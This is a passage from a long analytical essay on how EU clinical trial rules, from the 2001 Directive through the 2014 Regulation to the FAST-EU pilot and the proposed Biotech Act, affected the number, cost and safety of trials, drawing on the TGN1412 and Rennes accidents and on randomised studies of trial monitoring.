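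While the society's treatment optimisation studies fell from 33 to two, its drug trials grew to 16, with almost 1,100 patients. Berdel, Dreyling and colleagues (2026), in *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*, say that these drug trials ran under the Directive and that there were none in 2002. On these figures, the society's studies that tested treatments fell by 45%, from 33 to 18. Some of the 16 may be work that the society would once have called treatment optimisation, but others may be tests of new drugs, which answer different questions.

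Meanwhile, the number of registries rose from one to 28, with more than 1,800 patients in total. A registry records what treatment patients received and how they fared. Berdel and colleagues write that registries often replaced optimisation studies. This is the clearest case of researchers changing the type of study instead of moving or dropping it. Children in Germany still received treatment under common standards, and researchers still learned something from them. But a registry, like any study without random assignment, is a poor way to find out whether a shorter course of chemotherapy works as well as a longer one.

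The figures span fifteen years, and Berdel and colleagues accept that they do not prove that the Directive caused the change. The success of the earlier studies is another possible cause. By the early 2000s, survival without relapse in some childhood cancers had reached about 90%. Under the usual statistical conventions, a trial needs about 80 patients in each group to detect a cut in treatment failures from 40% to 20%, but about 430 to detect a cut from 10% to 5%. Germany had about 2,220 new cancers in people under 18 in 2017, spread over many diseases, so some trials would have become harder to run under any law.

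Berdel and colleagues also give figures from an ethics committee in Westphalia, in north-west Germany. Between 2006 and 2012, the number of academic drug trials it considered fell from six to two and company trials fell from 38 to 29, while registries rose from one to 11. The pattern is the same, though the numbers are small and begin after the law took effect.

### Trials that researchers dropped or broke up

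Other academic studies stopped altogether. McMahon and colleagues list a trial for fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, and a trial of melatonin to treat weight loss in cancer patients. A research group in Cardiff reported by the end of 2005 that it had "almost stopped doing drug studies". McMahon and colleagues are academics who run trials and were campaigning for lighter rules, and they collected cases that supported their argument. But the cases are specific, and it is hard to see how a university group could have moved these studies overseas.

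The reasons were often mundane. Knaapen and colleagues describe a trial that compared antibiotics with immediate surgery for children with appendicitis. Because the ordinary antibiotic counted as a trial drug, it cost at least €268 per patient instead of €37.

International studies of rare cancers faced a further difficulty because they need patients from many countries. According to Cancer Research UK's *EU red tape hampers international cancer trials* (2007), differences between national versions of the Directive made collaboration harder. Late in 2006, more than 200 specialists in sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue, met in Stuttgart to discuss what to do. *Pan-European Sarcoma Trials* (Carrle, Dantonello and Bielack, 2007) reports that some speakers feared a planned joint European study of one soft-tissue cancer would fail. One speaker proposed that groups return to their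 1990s practice of running separate randomised studies with similar designs. The speaker thought this was far from ideal but better than stopping.

That would be another kind of redesign, in which the patients stay in Europe and the trials still take place, but each may be too small to give a clear answer. This outcome was not inevitable. Attendees at the same meeting heard that a joint European and American bone cancer trial was working well, after organisers in Austria and Switzerland had put a lot of effort into finding sponsors and insurance.

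Taken with Hartmann's figures, this makes abandonment and redesign much more likely than relocation for academic research.

### Europe's share of the world's trials

The current argument in Brussels is mostly about company trials in a later period. In its 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act, which would reform the trial rules again, the European Commission wrote that the EEA's share of company trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023. The European Commission's *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026) reports a fall from 18% to 9%. The two sets of figures are consistent because the second also includes academic trials. Both match the counts that Nedog presented for EFPIA.

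| | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company trials worldwide | 5,802 | 7,990 | +38% |
| Company trials in the EEA | 1,287 | 997 | −23% |
| EEA share of company trials | 22% | 12% | −44% |
| All trials worldwide | 13,255 | 22,041 | +66% |
| All trials in the EEA | 2,424 | 1,978 | −18% |
| EEA share of all trials | 18% | 9% | −51% |

Europe's share of company trials fell by nearly half, from 22% to 12%, but its number of company trials fell by only 23% because the world total grew by 38%. If Europe had kept its 1,287 company trials while the rest of the world grew as it did, its share would still have dropped to about 15.5%. Growth elsewhere therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the lost share.

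Even the 23% fall depends on the last year of data. Europe had 1,602 company trial starts in 2021, during the pandemic, and both series were still above their 2013 level in 2022. The whole net fall therefore comes from 2023, and registries may still revise that year's count. The registries listed in the report behind Nedog's presentation include the EU's old trial database but not the portal that replaced it under the Regulation, so trials entered only in the new portal would be missing. Many sponsors also use the American registry, so the gap may be small, but the 2023 figure alone is weak evidence.

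The Directive does not explain this timing well. It applied from 2004, but company trials in Europe did not peak in this series until 2021. The drop after that coincides with the end of the pandemic boom and with the switch to the Regulation, and either could have contributed.

Academic trials in the EEA, estimated by subtracting company trials from the total, fell by about 14% between 2013 and 2023. Company trials fell more, whereas after 2004 academic sponsors suffered more. The comparison is approximate because registries do not always record the type of sponsor properly.

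China's growth is the obvious rival explanation. Its share of company trials rose from 5% to 18%, and it accounted for about half of the growth in the world total. Among all trials, its share rose from 8% to 29%, and it accounted for about 60% of the growth. Most of its trials are academic. Nedog's explanations include a growing list of drugs covered by Chinese public insurance, a large pool of previously untreated patients, and more Chinese companies developing drugs. Most of the growth came from trials run only in China, which Europe would probably not have hosted.

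But China doesn't explain the whole decline. When company trials with a Chinese site are left out of the world total, the EEA's share still falls from about 23% to 15%. This overcorrects slightly, because some of those trials also had European sites. Between 2018 and 2023, company trial starts fell by 29% in the EEA but only 7% in the United States. The number of patients in trials with a European site fell by about a fifth, so larger trials did not make up for the loss.

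Difficulty recruiting patients is a more likely explanation for the gap with the United States. In the EFPIA report, IQVIA analysts suspect that European hospitals struggle to recruit for trials limited to narrow groups of patients, partly because researchers have limited access to health data. Trials have also become more complicated, and the time from application to first dose has lengthened in most Western countries. Switzerland slowed sharply between 2021 and 2022, even though it has not adopted the EU Regulation.

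Funding for young companies probably matters too. The Commission's proposal puts venture capital for health biotechnology between 2015 and mid-2025 at €219 billion in the United States and €25 billion in the EU. Small companies often run their first trials close to home, so a region with fewer of them will host fewer early trials even if none leave. According to the IQVIA Institute, companies headquartered in Europe started fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024, while American and Japanese companies started more.

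The evidence on costs is thin, since neither Hartmann nor the EFPIA analysis compares what a trial costs in different regions. But cheap labour cannot be the main explanation. Hartmann found that over the decade to 2009, trial applications grew by about 7% a year in the United States, 8% in Canada and 4% in Japan, all countries where running a hospital is not cheap. In South Korea and China they grew by 30% or more, from a low base.

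The effect of drug prices is even harder to assess. Thacker and colleagues mention the commercial prospects of approved medicines as one influence on where companies run trials, and China's expanding list of insured drugs is consistent with that. But a company can test a drug in Spain and earn most of its revenue from it in America, so lower European prices are a weak reason to move a trial compared with delaying the drug's sale in Europe.

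Some trials have probably moved out of Europe, most likely early ones. The EFPIA report found that Europe's share fell particularly in phase 1 trials and in cell and gene therapy trials. It suggests that more favourable regulation and funding helped China attract cell and gene therapy trials. Small early trials are also the easiest for a company to place elsewhere. But counts by region cannot confirm that these trials moved.

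Differences within Europe are also too large for EU law to explain. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of company trials starting each year fell by 33% in Germany, from 618 to 417, but only from 491 to 485 in Spain. It fell by 23% in the United Kingdom, which had left the EU and did not apply the Regulation. The EFPIA report attributes part of the German decline to long contract negotiations between companies and research institutions, and to strict data protection law that may slow recruitment. For Spain, it cites early preparation for the Regulation and a rise in companies' spending on trials, from €479 million in 2012 to €834 million in 2022.

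## Did the added procedure make trial participants safer?

Europe lost some academic trials because of the law, but the law might still have been worth having if it prevented injuries. To judge whether it did, it helps to separate rules that address a danger directly from rules that require documentation.

If the sponsor of lowagliflozin doses one volunteer and waits a day before dosing the next, a bad reaction hurts one person instead of a whole group. Raising the dose in small steps also limits harm, as does a stopping rule that specifies in advance which symptoms will end the dosing. An independent reviewer can turn down a reckless plan, and an honest explanation lets a volunteer say no. Insurance helps a volunteer who is injured, though it can't prevent the injury.

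A dated signature on a consent form or a certificate for a batch of the drug shows whether the team did what it promised. Records like these can protect people indirectly if somebody reads them in time, for example when a report of a seizure in Warsaw stops a doctor in Lyon from giving the next dose. But a team can keep perfect records while carrying out a dangerous plan, which is roughly what happened in London in 2006.

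### TGN1412 in London

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat rheumatoid arthritis and a form of leukaemia. On 13 March 2006, the contract research company Parexel gave it to people for the first time. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), staff dosed eight healthy volunteers at ten-minute intervals, six with the drug and two with a placebo. Symptoms began within one to two hours. By midnight, all six men given the drug needed intensive care for a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use as signals. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

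The sixth man received the drug at 9:00, an hour after the first, so staff had little or no chance to learn from the first man's reaction. Waiting a few hours after the first dose would very likely have spared the other five.

The reviewers had seen the dosing plan. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, approved the trial about a month after receiving a valid application. Its medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the short intervals between doses or the plans for treating a cytokine storm. The ethics committee asked sensible questions about other matters, including the high payment to volunteers, screening for tuberculosis and an information sheet it found too technical. It also asked for an immunologist's opinion. Three immunologists replied, but only one dealt directly with the trial's design, writing on TeGenero's own headed paper that the risk of a cytokine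 reaction was low, though not zero. The committee then approved the trial.

The MHRA missed the flaw in a review that Britain had not required for healthy-volunteer trials before the Directive.

The animal data had been misleading. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the first human dose was 500 times smaller than the dose that seemed safe in animals. Scientists later proposed that monkeys' T cells carry the drug's target differently from human ones, but *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, considers this explanation incomplete. Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences had already warned of the general problem in a November 2005 report. It said that a drug could be so specific to humans that it would barely affect test animals, and that this was true of most antibodies of this kind. Several MHRA staff had contributed to the report in a personal capacity.

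The MHRA found afterwards that the manufacturer had made the drug properly and that Parexel had followed the approved protocol. Pharmafile's *Closer scrutiny for high-risk clinical trials* (2006) reports that an expert group under Gordon Duff blamed the laboratory and animal tests, even though those tests met the regulatory requirements, so checking compliance more thoroughly would not have helped the six men.

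The authorisation system did help after the accident. The MHRA suspended the trial the next day and reviewed its approvals of 40 earlier first-in-human trials of similar antibodies. It also identified six first-in-human trials that had not yet started, and all six sponsors agreed to wait for expert advice. From May 2006, it required an outside expert opinion before approving the riskiest first-in-human trials. A regulator that received only a brief notification of each trial would have struggled to do this so quickly.

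Another British change may have weakened protection. Officials told ethics committees that they could generally leave the safety of drug trials to the MHRA. This avoided duplicated work but removed a second check. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that ethics committees were supposed to have statistical expertise, while the MHRA did not have to carry out a statistical assessment.

### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

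Ten years later, the Portuguese company Bial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug intended for conditions such as chronic pain and anxiety. It blocks an enzyme called FAAH, which helps regulate the body's own cannabis-like substances. Another contract company, Biotrial, ran the trial in Rennes, in western France. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without a serious reaction. Biotrial then gave other volunteers the drug every day for five or six days. Six people in the highest-dose group went to hospital. One died and four suffered brain damage, according to *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (Medical Xpress, 2016).

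The first volunteer entered hospital on 10 January 2016. The next morning Biotrial dosed the others again, and it stopped the trial only that afternoon. France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, identified three major failings, which Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Pas de cause identifiée mais trois manquements majeurs* (2016) lists:

- Biotrial had not kept itself well enough informed about the sick volunteer before giving the next dose;
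- it had not told the other volunteers what had happened, so they could not give informed consent to continue;
- it did not inform the French medicines regulator, ANSM, until 14 January.

A stopping rule that paused all dosing whenever a volunteer went to hospital would have addressed the most urgent of these failings. It is unclear how much harm the extra dose did.

The report was late, but four days is within the Directive's seven-day limit for reporting an unexpected life-threatening reaction. This may be partly why the health minister, Marisol Touraine, described the failings as poor crisis management and not as breaches of the regulations, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

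The French inquiries largely cleared the approval process. ANSM's *Summary of conclusions* (2016) records its expert committee's view that the animal results were good enough to begin human testing. The final report from IGAS (2016) did not fault the conditions under which ANSM authorised the trial, but it called for a rethink of how first-in-human trials protect volunteers. Touraine likewise told reporters that ANSM had followed the rules but that they needed strengthening.

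The committee thought the drug had most likely caused the damage by binding to brain structures other than its target. It also criticised the repeated doses as far too high, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. American and European regulators later agreed that the damage was specific to this drug. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

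Animal studies had shown some warning signs. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a review of this class of drugs, describes several deaths as researchers raised the dose to find the most that animals could tolerate. Deaths are not unusual in such studies, but some animals were also weak and unsteady at doses below the toxic level. This was a reason to raise the human dose slowly, though that is easier to see with hindsight.

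### New guidance on first doses

According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, the London accident led the EMA to publish a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007, and the agency revised it after Rennes. Under the 2007 version, sponsors were supposed to identify the particular risks of a first trial and plan how to reduce them. The revision also covers the later parts of early trials, including how far and how fast to raise the dose.

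Thinking about the starting dose changed in an important way. A common method was to give people a fraction of the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals. That works badly if the drug hardly acts on the animals. The alternative is to start below the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any biological effect in humans, which may require tests on human cells. *New test could weed out dangerous drug trials* (Hopkin, 2006) reported that immunologists studying the London accident had developed a laboratory test that they said might have revealed the danger of TGN1412.

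Duff's group also recommended that researchers in similar trials give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to appear before dosing anyone else. The Royal Statistical Society wanted every first-in-human protocol to justify the interval between volunteers and the size of each dose increase. These justifications are also paperwork, but they directly concern the decision that went wrong in London.

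### Two randomised tests of lighter monitoring

Much of the everyday procedure in a trial is monitoring, in which the sponsor sends staff to each hospital to compare the trial data with patients' medical records and check the consent forms. When the Directive came into force, academic sponsors were unsure how much monitoring they had to do. Two groups of researchers tested whether sponsors could safely do less.

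*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the German study, ADAMON. The researchers randomly assigned the 213 sites of 11 academic trials, all of low or intermediate risk, to either intensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At the intensive sites, monitors checked all data for every patient. At the risk-adapted sites, they checked every consent form but checked other key data for only a sample of patients, usually 20% or 50%. Low-risk sites normally received a single visit.

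At or near the end of each trial, auditors reviewed the files without knowing which type of monitoring each site had received. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, patient selection, treatment, measurement of the main outcome, and reporting of serious adverse events. They counted only problems that monitoring had not already corrected.

The French study, OPTIMON, used a similar design and measure but did not count treatment errors. Its results are available in Klatte's doctoral thesis, which contains a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research.

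| | ADAMON | OPTIMON |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 11 randomised trials | 22, including 15 randomised trials |
| Sites in the analysis | 156 | 68 |
| Patients in the analysis | 1,618 | 759 |
| Patients with a major problem, lighter monitoring | 59% | 40% |
| Patients with a major problem, intensive monitoring | 64% | 34% |
| Extra cost of intensive monitoring | 2.7 times the hours on site | 3.4 times the travel and staff costs |
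| Met its target for showing that lighter monitoring is no worse? | Yes | No |

Both studies set a limit in advance on how much worse lighter monitoring could be and still count as acceptable. In ADAMON, the limit was 82% higher odds of a major problem. This was generous, because the researchers chose it when they expected problems in only 5–10% of patients. At the much higher rates they found, it would have allowed lighter monitoring to add as many as 15 percentage points to the share of patients with a problem. But the result was well within the limit. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the odds were about 4% lower with lighter monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% lower to 39% higher. If intensive monitoring had any benefit, it lowered the share of patients with a problem by at most about eight points.

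OPTIMON was less reassuring. Its estimate favoured intensive monitoring by 8%, and the data were consistent with a difference as large as 22%, twice the 11% that the researchers had agreed to accept. The biggest gap was in eligibility, where 12% of patients at the lightly monitored sites had a major problem, compared with 6% at the others. This matters because enrolling the wrong patients can be dangerous. Consent problems were less common under lighter monitoring, affecting 7% of patients compared with 10% under intensive monitoring. This may be because staff at the lightly monitored sites used a special procedure to check consent forms remotely.

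Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines the two studies and finds that lighter monitoring multiplied the risk of a major problem by 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. It reports moderate certainty that lighter monitoring is no worse. That seems slightly too confident, because at the upper end of the interval OPTIMON's 34% risk would rise to 45%, which few sponsors would call equivalent.

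Of the 292 consent problems that auditors found in ADAMON, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. More seriously, doctors ignored a rule for changing the treatment in 227 cases, and in 166 they did not take the measurement that would have triggered such a change, or took it late. Neither kind of monitoring seemed to prevent these mistakes, since sites did not make fewer of them with later patients. Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the violations on complicated or poorly justified protocols, which more visits would not fix.

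One result counts against lighter monitoring. Among serious adverse events that sites reported late or not at all, 31% were still unreported at the audit under lighter monitoring, compared with 18% under intensive monitoring. This matters because a safety board can't act on events it doesn't know about. The comparison doesn't account for differences between sites, but it is plausible that monitors who read every file find events that staff missed.

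Neither study measured injuries. ADAMON also left out high-risk trials, because they would have needed almost full monitoring even under its risk-adapted plan. The results therefore support lighter monitoring of ordinary academic trials, an approach the Regulation later adopted for "low-intervention" trials. They provide no evidence about relaxing supervision when a new antibody is first given to humans.

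A large HIV trial called START tested whether sponsors could drop routine site visits. All 196 sites had checks by their own staff and statistical checks by a central team, and about half also received a yearly visit. Monitoring found a major problem for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. None of the problems involved inadequate consent or fraud. The visits cost about $2 million, or very roughly $38,000 for each additional participant with a detected problem. A sponsor could probably spend that money better, for example by visiting only the sites whose data look odd. In a small comparison by Knott and colleagues, described by Klatte, 11 of 12 sites flagged by a statistical check had major problems, compared with two of nine other sites. A larger British study called TEMPER found a much smaller difference, 88% against 81%, but it widened to 86% against 60% when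 the researchers excluded problems with renewing patients' consent.

### Berdel's search for safety gains

Wolfgang Berdel searched the medical literature for evidence that the rules on good clinical practice had improved trial quality or participants' safety compared with the years before 2004. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* reports that the search found none. McMahon and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2009.

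For a phase 1 trial of a new cancer drug in 1981, Berdel sent the German authorities a letter, two published articles and a folder of documents. The university's ethics board held a hearing, and the trial began within a month. It enrolled 16 patients and cost 60,000 Deutschmarks, or about €30,000. Berdel estimates that legal and administrative work for a comparable trial now costs about €200,000 and takes well over a year and a half. One application in 2016 ran to more than 3,000 pages.

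These figures come from one doctor's experience and aren't adjusted for inflation, and Berdel blames two German hospital reforms as well as the Directive. The article is an opinion piece with few details of the literature search. More importantly, finding no evidence of benefit doesn't show that there was no benefit. The article also gives no injury rates for the older trials, so it cannot show that they were just as safe. Still, it is fair to expect supporters of a costly safety rule to have looked for its effects, and Berdel is right that lawmakers introduced this one without testing it first.

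### Patients who could not consent and trials that never ran

In emergency medicine, a rule meant to protect patients made it hard to test treatments for them. Someone in cardiac arrest cannot agree to join a trial. The Directive required consent from a legal representative in such cases, but doctors may have only minutes to start treatment and often cannot find one. Researchers in Austria noticed the problem before the law applied. Britain solved it only in December 2006, when an amendment allowed emergency trials to enrol patients who could not consent, as McMahon and colleagues recount. For more than two and a half years, British researchers therefore had great difficulty testing emergency drugs in these patients, and doctors still had to treat them, with less evidence to guide their decisions.

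McMahon and colleagues also argue that losing trials harms people who would have taken part, because patients in trials often do better than other patients. This argument is weak, since trials tend to enrol fitter patients and take place in better hospitals. There is a stronger argument that losing trials harms future patients. Suppose 10,000 people a year are treated for an illness, half with each of two standard drugs, and nobody knows that one drug leads to two more deaths per hundred patients than the other. Each year of delay in finding this out leads to 100 more deaths. Even if only one in five such comparisons would reveal a difference of that size, a year's delay would lead to an average of 20 more deaths per comparison.

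Extra procedure could save very few participants in a trial comparing two standard drugs. The Directive treated trials of drugs like TGN1412 in much the same way, though for those a month's delay to find an independent immunologist would have been worthwhile.

From the 1970s, German doctors compared cancer treatments in one academic trial after another, and Berdel credits this approach with better survival in acute myeloid leukaemia. It is hard to say how many such improvements Europe missed after 2004, because nobody knows what the trials that were never run would have found.

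### What accident counts miss

Disasters in first-in-human trials are so rare that even a very effective law might not visibly change their number. Suppose Europe runs 1,000 phase 1 trials a year and, under the old rules, one in 5,000 ends in disaster. That is an average of two disasters a decade. If a new law halves the risk, the average falls to one, but there is still a 26% chance of two or more in a decade. If the law has no effect, there is a 41% chance of one or none. The accidents in London and Rennes therefore show that reviews under the Directive missed two dangerous plans, but not that the Directive failed to make early trials safer overall.

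Better data on smaller harms would help, and regulators were in a good position to provide it because sponsors were sending them hundreds of thousands of safety reports a year. Yet the Royal Statistical Society had to file a freedom of information request to ask how often first-in-human trials in Britain caused serious reactions. It recommended that the MHRA publish these figures every year, and that regulators help companies share data on serious reactions so that they could learn from each other's accidents.

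Common standards and inspections can help in ways that injury figures don't show. Within about three weeks of the London accident, the MHRA was able to rule out a bad batch or a departure from the protocol, partly because it could check manufacturing and dosing records. Investigators could then concentrate on the drug and how its developer had tested it. The ADAMON audits were also valuable, because they found major problems in 62% of patients when the researchers had expected 5–10%.

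Public registration protects people who are not in the trial. If a company hides a failed study, another company may unknowingly expose new volunteers to the same danger, and doctors may prescribe a drug they would otherwise avoid. Klatte cites research in which the share of randomised trials registered in advance rose from 61% in 2007 to 83% in 2012. The Directive explains only part of this rise, because a group of leading medical journal editors had recommended in 2004 that journals publish only registered trials.

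## How has the EU tried to repair its trial rules?

Regulators began to repair the Directive before lawmakers did. In 2009 Europe's national medicines agencies started the Voluntary Harmonisation Procedure, a joint review for trials planned in several countries. The sponsor of lowagliflozin could send one electronic file to a coordinator. The regulators read it at the same time, compared their concerns and returned a single list of questions. The sponsor still had to apply formally in each country afterwards, but the regulators had already settled their scientific disagreements and could answer quickly.

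This dealt with the "chain reaction" in which a change requested in Poland reopened an approval in Spain. It kept every safeguard, because every regulator still read the file and could refuse the trial. But regulators could decline to take part, and most ethics committees stayed outside the scheme, so sponsors still went through a separate ethics review in every country.

### What the 2014 Regulation changed

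The EU adopted the Regulation in April 2014. It made joint review compulsory for multinational trials and put regulators and ethics committees on the same timetable. A sponsor now files one application through one EU portal, however many countries are involved. Part I of the application contains the science, including the protocol, the animal data and the manufacturing file. Part II covers local matters, such as consent forms, recruitment, insurance and the suitability of the hospitals.

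The reporting member state leads the review of Part I. It has 26 days to write a first assessment, the other countries have 12 days to comment, and the reporting state then has a week to merge the comments. The sponsor answers a single set of questions, which spares it from conflicting demands. Another country can still keep the trial out of its own hospitals, but only on the grounds that patients would receive worse treatment than usual, that the trial breaks particular national laws, or that concerns about safety or the reliability of the data remain unresolved. The safety ground is broad enough to cover a reckless dosing plan that the reporting member state missed.

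Each country reviews Part II itself, since an assessor in Lisbon can't easily judge a Polish consent form or tell whether a ward in Warsaw is equipped for emergencies. The country then issues a single decision that covers both the regulator's view and the ethics committee's. Sponsors no longer file separately with the two bodies, or with dozens of hospital committees. The country must still refuse a trial if an ethics committee gives a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country.

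The Regulation sets a maximum length for every step.

| Step | Complete file, no questions | Gaps in the file and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the file | 10 days | 25 days |
| Assessing Parts I and II | 45 days | 76 days |
| Issuing the decision | 5 days | 5 days |
| **Total** | **60 days** | **106 days** |

Sponsors face deadlines too. A sponsor has at most 12 days to answer questions, and if it misses that deadline for Part I, its application lapses in every country. A drug company with a regulatory department can usually respond in time, but a university team may not be able to if its only statistician is away.

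The Regulation also changed the rules on tacit approval. Under the Directive, an ethics committee could block a trial by failing to reply, as many Italian committees did in the Naples study. Under the Regulation, if a country misses its deadline for a decision, the shared conclusion on Part I becomes its decision. Silence from the reporting member state does not count as approval, so the trial still can't start until that country has finished the scientific assessment. The protection is weaker for Part II. Read literally, the rule could let a trial begin in a country where nobody has finished reviewing the consent form.

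The Regulation created a "low-intervention" category for low-risk trials. These trials must use approved drugs, either as approved or in another way that published evidence supports, and any extra tests must add no more than minimal risk. Sponsors can do less monitoring and keep fewer records, and they need no separate insurance if an existing scheme covers injuries. The trials still require ethics review, consent and safety reporting, and the ADAMON results suggest that lighter monitoring does little to reduce participants' protection. But the new category did not shorten the time allowed for review. In 2012 the Commission had proposed giving reviewers ten days for the scientific assessment of such trials, but the final law gave them 45 days, the same as for any other trial.

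Several smaller changes addressed specific complaints about the Directive. Sponsors now send reports of unexpected serious reactions to one EU database, instead of sending about seven copies to different bodies. Hospitals in different countries can share the sponsor's duties by contract. Under strict conditions, doctors can enrol an emergency patient before anyone has consented, but they must seek consent as soon as possible. The Regulation also added protections by requiring sponsors to report serious breaches of the rules within seven days and to publish a plain-language summary of their results.

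### Waiting for the portal

None of this took effect for almost eight years. The Regulation could not apply until six months after the Commission confirmed that the portal worked, and the EMA, which was responsible for getting the portal built, was years late. The new rules applied from 31 January 2022.

Tying the law to the software was a mistake because it delayed rules that did not need a portal. A single application does need one, but lawmakers could have let the rules on shared sponsorship, emergency enrolment and cheaper insurance for low-risk trials start in 2016. Instead, academic researchers spent six more years under provisions that the EU had already agreed to replace.

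For the first year, sponsors could choose between the old and new systems. From 31 January 2023 they had to use the portal for every new trial, and by 31 January 2025 they had to move all their ongoing trials into it. Regulators therefore had to process a backlog of old trials while still learning the new procedure.

The portal had many faults at first, and the EMA published lists of known problems and workarounds. Some of its limits come from the procedure it was built to enforce. For example, sponsors generally have to wait for a decision on one substantial change to a trial before submitting another, even if the two are unrelated.

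### Why approval still takes 113 days

In its proposal for the next reform, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), the European Commission puts the average time to a decision on a multinational trial at 113 days and says that most competing regions decide within 60. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the 60 days start once a regulator has accepted the file as complete, while the EU average may include the time spent checking it.

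Even so, 113 days is surprisingly long, a week more than the 106 days in the table. This is partly because reviewers can take another 50 days for gene therapies and some other advanced products. But if one trial in ten used all that extra time, it would add only five days to the average. Deadlines that fall on weekends or holidays also move later, and the clocks stop over Christmas. Ordinary trials must still be using nearly all the time the law allows, or running past it.

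Joint review helps to explain this. In the earlier lowagliflozin example, there was an 83% chance that at least one of eight countries would object, and the Regulation does not change that. It collects the objections into one list, which is an improvement, but one country's question about Part I now extends the assessment for all eight. Under the Directive, the sponsor could start early in the countries that had no questions. The longer timetable is now normal for large trials.

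Ethics review is the other main source of repetition. Sidley's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's analysis of the proposal, lists parallel ethics committee reviews among the reasons the Regulation disappointed sponsors, along with long and unpredictable timelines. Eight committees may read versions of the same consent form, and some countries ask their committee to examine the protocol too. A sponsor that wants to open a trial everywhere at once still has to wait for the slowest committee.

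### FAST-EU, a trial run of 70 days

At the end of January 2026, national regulators began a pilot called FAST-EU to test how much faster they could review trial applications without a new law. HPRA's *FAST-EU* (2026), a notice from Ireland's medicines regulator, says regulators will make a final decision within 70 days of submission, including the time the sponsor takes to answer questions.

The pilot saves time mainly by overlapping the steps. *FAST-EU* (Lunzer, 2026), a presentation by one of the Austrian regulators who devised the pilot, describes the timetable. Reviewers start assessing the science while colleagues are still checking the file. All deadlines run in whole weeks from the day of submission, so a weekend never extends them and a delay at one step does not push back the next. The sponsor's file has a scientific core, mostly in English and the same for every country, and national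 documents such as translations, insurance certificates and consent forms.

All the reviewers remain in this process, and the sponsor has no fewer questions to answer. But assessors sometimes start work on a file that turns out to be incomplete, and ethics committees have very little spare time. The national documents are complete only in the third week, and the reporting member state's ethics committee should meet in the fourth and the others in the fifth. A volunteer committee that meets once a month will struggle to keep to that schedule. Lunzer also calls the current portal a particular challenge for ethics committees, and expects a modified one would let them finish checking their documents earlier.

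Strasser reports in *Facilitating and Accelerating Strategic Clinical Trials in the EU* that sponsors had submitted 83 expressions of interest by May 2026, from which the coordinators selected 19 trials. The coordinators had planned for two a month and managed about four. The selected trials involved an average of 8.4 countries, and one involved 22. By Strasser's count, seven had finished the procedure, nine were under way and three had not yet applied.

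Early results suggest that regulators in very different countries can finish a joint review in about ten weeks. AGES's *FAST-EU* (2026), from the Austrian agency that employs both Lunzer and Strasser, reports that the first three trials to finish review met the 70-day target or came close. The 15 trials selected by then ranged from phase 1 to phase 3, and almost half concerned cancer or blood diseases.

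It is much less clear that they could do so for every trial. Sponsors volunteered and needed a ready or nearly ready file to get a place, so they were probably better prepared than average. The coordinators arranged the places by email and spread the work so that no country had too much. Four trials a month is only about 5% of the roughly 900 multinational trials the EU authorises each year. An assessor who gives priority to one trial may also be delaying another.

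The 70 days also exclude the wait for a place. Sponsors can apply during one short window each month and then submit the following month, so a sponsor that misses a window could wait several weeks before the 70 days begin.

The regulators missed a chance to measure how much time the new procedure saved. They had about four requests for each place, although some were repeats for the same trial, and the sponsors they turned down went through the standard procedure. If the coordinators had drawn lots, they could have compared the two groups to isolate the effect of the procedure. Because they chose the trials themselves, any comparison will mix that effect with the effect of their choices.

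The pilot should run until early 2027, when the regulators plan to expand it. The European Commission says a €4.7 million programme will then take it over.

### What the Biotech Act would change

The Commission proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. Most of it concerns the biotechnology industry, but its changes to the Regulation would apply to trials of any medicine, according to *The Proposed European Biotech Act, 100 Days On* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day. The figures below come from that summary.

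| Procedure | Limit now | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| New multinational trial, with questions | 106 days | 76 days |
| New multinational trial, no questions | 75 days | 47 days |
| Substantial change to a trial, with questions | 96 days | 47 days |
| Extra time for gene and cell therapies | 50 days | none |

Sidley gives the first proposed limit as 75 days, but the difference is unimportant. Science|Business' *First part of the long-awaited Biotech Act aims to cut clinical trial* reports that the EU's health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, spoke of the reform bringing approval down to 47–50 days on average. That is harder to accept, because 47 days is the limit for applications that raise no questions, and sponsors told the Commission in 2012 that regulators had questions or objections in about 80% of cases. If that were still true and reviewers used all their time, as they seem to now,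 the average would be about 70 days. To reach 50, regulators would have to ask far fewer questions or finish well before their deadlines.

Another proposed change would create a core dossier for each trial drug. At present, if lowagliflozin's sponsor runs three trials, it submits the same manufacturing and animal data three times. Instead, one member state would hold a single file on the drug and check that it was complete, and later applications would refer to it. American sponsors already had something similar in 2006, when Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles compared the European and American systems. The change would probably not remove any protection, and review might even be safer with one current file than with several versions of different ages.

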